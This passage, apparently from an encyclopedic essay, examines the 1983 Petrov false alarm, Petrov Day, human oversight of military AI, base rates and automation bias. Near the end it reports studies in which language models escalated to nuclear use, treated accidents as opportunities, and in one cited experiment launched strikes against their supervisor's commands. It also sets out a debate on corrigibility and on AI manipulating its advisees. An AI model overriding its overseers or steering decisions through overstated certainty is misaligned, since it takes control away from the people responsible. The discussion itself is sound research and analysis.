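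Ruby had stated the aim differently, saying the team hoped eventually to show that it could give 1,000 people the chance to be "a troll or a conscientious objector or a something" and that none of them would take it. This would test whether a large group can be trusted with a shared danger. Why each person refrains does not matter much for that test, and an objector with a sincere but mistaken reason would take the site down just as a vandal would.

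The exercise succeeds only if nobody presses the button, which is a demanding standard. Between 2019 and 2021 the organisers handed out nearly 600 codes, and one person used one. A single case is far too little to estimate a rate from, but if each person independently had a 1 in 600 chance of pressing the button, a group of 1,000 would have less than a one in five chance of getting through the day. The danger grows with the number of people who can act alone, even when almost all of them are reliable. That problem is real and worth dramatising, but it is rather remote from Petrov's situation, since he could not have started a war alone.

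Other organisers appealed to the day's origins. The LessWrong team member who chose the four virtues pointed out that Yudkowsky's post had asked readers to take a minute to not destroy the world, and that for years most celebrations had been about being the sort of people who don't. The EA Forum's staff argued in 2021 that more people would probably face decisions like Petrov's as the world progressed, and that the tradition was partly a way to practise not destroying things, "even when it's tempting". On this view, the objection wrongly centres on defiance, which was incidental to what Petrov did, and he would have deserved the same credit if his instructions had told him to distrust the computer.

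This answer is a fair defence of the choice of virtue but a weaker defence of the exercise, because Petrov's difficulty was that he could not tell what was happening, not that he was tempted to destroy anything. Practice at leaving a red button alone is unlikely to help someone facing a convincing false alarm. The misspelled notifications of 2023 and the duty officers' problem in 2024 at least required some judgment about evidence.

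Other critics think the lesson is not to build a button at all or, failing that, to require several people to agree before it works. They object that each year from 2019 to 2022 the organisers gave people the means to shut down a website that was otherwise in no danger, then treated its survival as an achievement. The 2022 bug supports these critics, because selecting users carefully doesn't help if the mechanism lets in the wrong ones.

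The obvious reply to the critics is that Petrov did not choose whether the missiles existed, and most people in his position won't either. Someone has to know how to behave around dangerous machinery that other people have built. But the history supports the critics more than the ritual does. If Podvig is right, the main protection against a false alarm in 1983 was the launch procedure, and Petrov Day does not honour the people who designed it.

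## What the episode shows about human judgment and automated systems

Writers on military AI mostly tell the Petrov story to defend keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, used it this way in *Army of None* (2018). He argued that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do, without understanding the consequences.

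Many people still make this argument. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses Petrov to argue for human control and asks whether military AI would leave room for disobedience like his. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, the journalist Keating (2026) writes that people who want a human in the loop presumably imagine someone like Petrov, but he doubts that such a person is enough.

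Vladimir Putin told the story at the Valdai forum on 1 October 2026. He said that any algorithm would have treated the signal as unambiguous grounds for an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, according to *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for Russian state media. By Khromov's definition, a satellite signal alone could not justify that kind of strike.

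The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- a machine gave a confident false alarm;
- a person corrected it;
- a machine in his place would not have;
- so people must keep such decisions.

The historical record supports the claims that the system raised a false alarm and that Petrov corrected it, although he remembered being only half sure that the alarm was false. The claim about what a machine would have done in his place is a guess, and it depends on the kind of machine.

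### What a better program would have concluded

Oko's computer looked for signals that resembled a missile launch. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that its analysis included how likely an attack was to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate. A simple calculation shows how much the base rate matters, though its numbers are only illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

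Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 10,000, the system would detect 95 percent of real attacks, and it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a quiet night. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack given an alarm is

(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.087,

or about 9 percent. Now suppose that the system would show only five missiles in 1 percent of the real attacks it detected, but in 50 percent of false alarms. The chance of an attack falls to about 0.2 percent. The same sum is easier to follow as a count of ten million imaginary nights.

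| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nights | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Nights with an alarm | 950 | 9,999 |
| Alarms showing only five missiles | about 10 | about 5,000 |

A detector can catch nearly every real attack and still give mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. A program could have done this arithmetic in 1983, so Putin was wrong about "any algorithm".

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 100, an alarm showing five missiles would leave a 16 percent chance that the attack was real, which is far too high to ignore. Petrov's 50-50 estimate would fit the other illustrative numbers only if he had put the chance of an attack at about 1 in 20 before the siren sounded. That is very high for a single night, even in September 1983.

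The episode therefore counts against this particular program more than against programs in general. Petrov still deserves some credit, because somebody has to supply the numbers. No data exist on how real nuclear attacks begin, so the figure of 1 percent is a judgment about American strategy. Petrov made that judgment himself, and he also knew things about Oko that its designers had not built into it, such as how unfinished it was. Telyashev (2026), in *Путин вспомнил историю о советском ракетчике на фоне внедрения ИИ в ВПК*, reports that Putin credited people with intuition and an ability to find unconventional solutions. Most of what Petrov used was more ordinary, and an engineer could have written it down in advance.

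Programming a warning system to discount small attacks has its own risk, however. An enemy who learned of the rule could open with five missiles aimed at the command bunkers. A person can be fooled that way too, but it is harder for an enemy to learn the rules he uses.

The phrase "in his place" also confuses Petrov's role with that of the Soviet leadership. Petrov assessed warnings and reported them to officers who had already received the alarm. A bad program in his post would have sent those officers a false report. Only a program in the leadership's place could have started a war, so an argument against automating one role does not necessarily apply to the other.

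### When people are the weak point

Even if a machine would have failed that night, one correct judgment is too little evidence to estimate how reliably people judge such alarms. With one success in one attempt, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 2.5 percent. We also know nothing about how often people would dismiss a real attack, because none has ever occurred. A system that always reported "false alarm" would have been right in 1983 and would never have been wrong about an American missile attack since.

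Defenders of human control can accept that people are unreliable, as long as people catch some errors that the machine misses and don't dismiss too many real warnings. Petrov's case shows that a person can catch such an error. How much it matters if people dismiss real warnings depends on whether the country plans to wait for explosions before it retaliates.

Petrov later came to believe that his colleagues would have reported an attack, which raises another objection. If he was right, the safeguard was his civilian education, or the luck that he was on duty, and the lesson is about whom to choose for the job. But his colleagues never faced that alarm, so his belief is untested. A staff with mixed backgrounds might at least include one person who doubts an alarm, whereas every copy of a conventional program will make the same mistake from the same data.

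A more practical worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Keating describes a case that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error. CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the AI, so automation bias is a likely but unproven explanation. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always passed on claims without saying how uncertain they were, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

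Short deadlines make this worse. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in the early days of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. He also cites a Bloomberg report that the United States used Maven, an AI command system, to help strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds. Many teams can check targets in parallel, but at that pace human approval may mean very little. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) predicts similar trouble in a nuclear crisis, where AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

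Petrov also had only minutes, but his operators could look at the satellite's pictures without going through the program that had raised the alarm. The analyst may not have had a similar way to check. Such independent evidence is the best reply to the worry about automation bias, but it also means that the case for human control depends on people having that evidence, because a person who sees only the machine's conclusion can do little except agree or guess.

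Distrust of machines can also be a mistake. Psychologists call unwarranted distrust algorithm aversion, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares it with automation bias at the US Military Academy and among the general public. Petrov's suspicion looks wise because Oko was wrong, but the same suspicion of a sound system can lead to disaster, as can misreading the system.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards them. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked properly. It concluded that a large part was probably played by stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which crew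 members unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

The Vincennes case is uncomfortable for anyone who admires Petrov's reasoning, because he too let his expectations override his screen. He was right to expect the Americans not to be suicidal, while the Vincennes crew wrongly expected an attack. Defenders of human control can fairly reply that Aegis displayed the altitude without showing what it meant, so a clearer display might have saved the airliner while leaving the captain in charge. But the case does show that people don't always correct machines, and sometimes get the facts wrong when the machine has them right.

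### Language models in simulated crises

Scharre had conventional software in mind. The systems armed forces are now adopting include large language models, which can consider how odd a five-missile attack would be as easily as Petrov could. Testing a model on the 1983 incident would prove little because its training text includes many accounts of it, so invented crises are a better test.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out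 nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Still, a model's apparent restraint when it has plenty of time is poor evidence of how it would behave if it had only ten minutes, as Petrov did.

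The rules of the game probably explain some of the aggression. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne also had no human players for comparison. Unlike Petrov, none of the models had to decide whether a warning was real. The accidents were the closest parallel, because the opponent saw the extreme action without knowing it was unintended. Some models treated their own accidents as an opportunity, reasoning that the other side might now think them reckless.

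A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It used 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

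Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. An average game of Payne's contained about 31 decisions, and a 2 percent chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of all games. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the rest of the gap presumably comes from the difference between giving one piece of advice with nothing at stake and losing a war over many turns.

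The more worrying result in Jensen's study, for anyone considering giving a model Petrov's job, is that answers to the same prompt often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency was not a sign of restraint. Jensen's study also had no human answers for comparison, and Petrov's guess about his colleagues suggests that officers might not agree with one another. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact rates matter less than how easily the setting changed them.

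### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, had said something similar. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2023, was meant to put the principle into American law.

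These promises would not have protected Petrov's job, because they cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was never his. A government could replace every officer at an early-warning centre with software and leave the launch decision to its president without breaking them. It is less obvious whether that would be a mistake. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes the argument that better automated warning could be more accurate and give leaders more time, and the base-rate calculation suggests how. But a leader whose only information comes from one machine is in the same position as the analyst with the Chinese ship.

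AI is coming closer to being used in this part of the system. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces through shared data and AI lists nuclear command and control as one of its five lines of effort. They also explain why outsiders would struggle to verify any promise about AI's use there. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty could tell two similar-looking Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off, but no comparable test exists for the behaviour of an AI system.

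Some governments may want to remove the human to make their nuclear threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO with nuclear weapons. They found some evidence, though not entirely consistent, that respondents took the threat more seriously when an automated system would carry it out. The logic is that no person could lose their nerve and hold back, which also means that nobody like Petrov could intervene.

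### Whether an AI should act as Petrov did

Even if Petrov was right to depart from his instructions, an AI willing to do the same might launch a strike against orders as well as refuse to launch one. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which language models in a simulation launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Until developers can ensure that an AI will overrule people only when it is right, they have reason to prefer a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction by the people responsible for it and does not manipulate them.

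A corrigible AI could do much of what Petrov did. It could doubt the alarm, explain why, and leave the decision to others. But in 2018 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, used Petrov to argue that even giving advice raises a problem.

In his scenario, Petrov thinks the attack pattern is unlikely and has decided not to alert his leaders. His corrigible AI asks whether he wants help, and he requests documentation on detection errors. He has time to start with only one of two introductory texts. If he reads text A, he will report an attack and perhaps set off a nuclear war. If he reads text B, he won't. If the AI declines to answer, he will report the attack because the interruption disrupted his thinking, although he would not have reported it if the AI had stayed silent. The AI can predict all of this, and whatever it does now will settle the outcome, so it is unclear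 which choice leaves the decision to Petrov.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the AI should pick the text that best meets Petrov's own standards, whatever conclusion it leads him to, rather than work backwards from what he will decide. Those standards might include being accurate, getting to the point and not manipulating him. People deliberate in a similar way when they choose a sensible way to think about a question before they know the answer.

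Armstrong was not persuaded. He thought that people's preferences about how to deliberate are at least as muddled as their other preferences, so the AI would choose among them and impose the result. He also thought it dangerous for an AI to follow a procedure that sounds good while ignoring that the procedure may lead to human extinction.

Christiano gives the better account of what it means not to manipulate someone. If one text is clearer and more accurate, the AI has a reason to choose it that Petrov would accept. Armstrong's objection is strongest when the texts are equally good, because then they differ only in their outcomes, and few people would want the AI to choose at random when one outcome is nuclear war. Another commenter suggested a partial solution in which the AI tells Petrov that the texts are inconclusive. This would still influence him, but openly and with information he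 could use.

Like Armstrong's AI, the historical Petrov was advising the people who would make the decision, and he may have expressed more certainty than he had. By Christiano's standard, an AI that overstated its certainty to steer the decision would be manipulating the people it served, even if it was trying to prevent a war. A corrigible AI in his post should have reported its doubts and the actual odds, but whether that would have been safe depends on how the officers receiving the report would have responded.
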